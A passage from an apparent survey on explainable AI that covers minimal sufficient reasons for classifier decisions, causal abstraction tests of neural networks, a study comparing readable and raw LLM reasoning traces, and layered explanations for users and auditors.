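People who knew one or two letters rated the personalised version higher on all seven questions. For example, those who knew one letter rated their confidence in understanding it at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for the default. Among people who knew three letters, only three of the seven differences were significant. A preference for explanations without undefined symbols is unsurprising, and the study did not test whether people understood what they read.

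### Minimal reasons for a classifier's decision

A classifier assigns each case to a category based on its features. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the classifier's output whatever the other features are, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set. Eiter and colleagues connect explanations of single decisions in logic-based AI to these minimal sets.

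Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income, or has both low debt and a guarantor. One applicant has all three.

| Features held fixed | Does approval always follow? |
|---|---|
| High income | Yes |
| Low debt and a guarantor | Yes |
| Low debt only | No, if income is low and there is no guarantor |
| Guarantor only | No, if income is low and debt is high |

The first two rows are both minimal sufficient reasons, although one is shorter. A program can find one by starting with all three features and dropping any that it doesn't need. If it tries to drop income first, it ends with low debt and a guarantor. If it tries to drop debt first, it then drops the guarantor too and ends with high income. To be sure of finding the smallest reason, it has to compare the alternatives.

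A minimal reason can still mislead an applicant. Someone who reads only "high income" may expect to be rejected if they lose their job, although low debt and a guarantor would still be enough for approval. A minimal reason can also be too short to learn from, like MYCIN's tetracycline rule. And if a decision depends on hundreds of features, such as the pixels of an image, the reason may be far too long to read even when nothing can be dropped from it.

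The guarantee also covers combinations of features that never occur, which can make a reason longer than readers need. A bank could limit the test to realistic applicants, much as χ limits the test for answer set programs, but it would then have to decide which applicants count as realistic.

### Simplifying a neural network

Neural networks have no written rules to shorten, so researchers can instead propose a simple account of what a network computes and test that account against the network's internal activity. Saribatur and colleagues mention this method, called causal abstraction, as a way to use abstraction beyond symbolic systems.

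A researcher might propose that a network that sums three numbers adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6. They then repeat the first run, but replace the activity in the part that supposedly stores the first sum with that part's activity from the second run. That part should now hold 9 instead of 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the output is still 6, the proposal is wrong about that part.

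Like the equation for answer set programs, the test requires the simple account and the full system to agree after translation. It also requires them to agree when someone interferes partway through the computation. If an account passes many such tests, there is good reason to think it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the network reaches its output. It may still be hard to read, because the test doesn't limit how many parts the account can have.

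### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but people may find it hard to follow as an explanation. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of reasoning for questions about the timing of events. The first was the raw trace from DeepSeek R1. The second and third were summaries of under 100 words and separate explanations, both of which GPT-4o-mini produced from the raw traces. The fourth came from an algorithm that extracted the relevant facts from the passage.

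Each participant saw five examples of one kind and rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. There were 25 people per kind, or 100 in all, according to the method section, but 125 according to the introduction.

| | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
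| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The raw traces did worst on every measure in the table, and significantly worse than the algorithm's version, but the researchers don't report significance tests for the summaries. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the same ranking, apparently from the same participants, so it doesn't add independent support. Participants only rated the reasoning, and the researchers didn't test whether those who read summaries could spot a wrong answer or predict the next one.

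The ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Summaries scored higher than the full traces for having no major gaps, even though they were condensed from those traces. The algorithm's version got the highest score (4.86) for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, although no model had produced that reasoning. The two questions that the paper calls measures of faithfulness cover gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the passage, not what happened inside the model.

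Researchers could test whether a summary is faithful by changing the fact it presents as decisive and checking whether the model's answer changes. How easy a summary is to read does not show whether it would pass this test. Even a perfect summary of a trace is only as faithful as the trace, which may leave out what determined the answer.

Developers also have a reason to keep the raw traces. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each kind of reasoning, and three of them answered most accurately after training on R1's traces. They conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the traces. This makes the explanations easier to read but removes any guarantee that they match the computation.

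Explanations from answer set programs are faithful in a more limited sense, because they show a valid derivation from the program's rules but not how the solver found the answer. An abstracted explanation shows a derivation from the shortened program, so it has the same risks as that program in any case outside χ.

### Can one explanation serve both a user and an auditor?

An auditor may need details that a user can do without. Suppose a loan program contains an unlawful condition that applicants must be under 60, and everyone in χ is younger. The condition never changes an answer, so removal deletes it from every explanation. A customer aged 30 doesn't need to see the condition, but an auditor who sees only the shorter explanations would never find it.

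The usual reply is to show a short explanation first and let readers open further levels. MYCIN did something similar with its WHY and HOW commands. An answer set system could keep the full trace and the mapping, so that a reader could open "water or mud" to see the actual habitat. Sreedharan and colleagues already arrange models of a task from simple to detailed, which would provide the levels for explaining a plan. Letting readers open levels would also help with expertise reversal, since novices and experts could choose different amounts of detail.

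Layers address the objection only if the reader knows that something is missing. An auditor has no reason to expand an explanation that looks complete, so a removed condition needs a visible mark, such as "1 condition met by all listed applicants". The auditor should also be able to inspect χ and the mapping, because a badly chosen list can hide the same condition in thousands of explanations. With language models, access to the trace behind a summary may not be enough, since the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

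There is little evidence that layered displays help. Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest letting users ask for more or less detail, but they haven't tested it. In the box-pushing game, players who saw gradually more detail as they kept making invalid moves finished faster on average than players who saw everything. But the program controlled the level of detail, and it is unclear whether adding detail gradually helped or just showing less overall. In the proof experiment with collapsible steps, some logicians opened every step, so the option to skip detail saved them no reading.

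Layered explanations could also make overreliance worse if users accept the short version and never look further. A direct test would compare a short explanation, a full one, and a short one that readers can expand. Some cases would contain an error in a step that the short version omits. Researchers could then check whether readers save time on ordinary cases and still expand the explanation when something is wrong.
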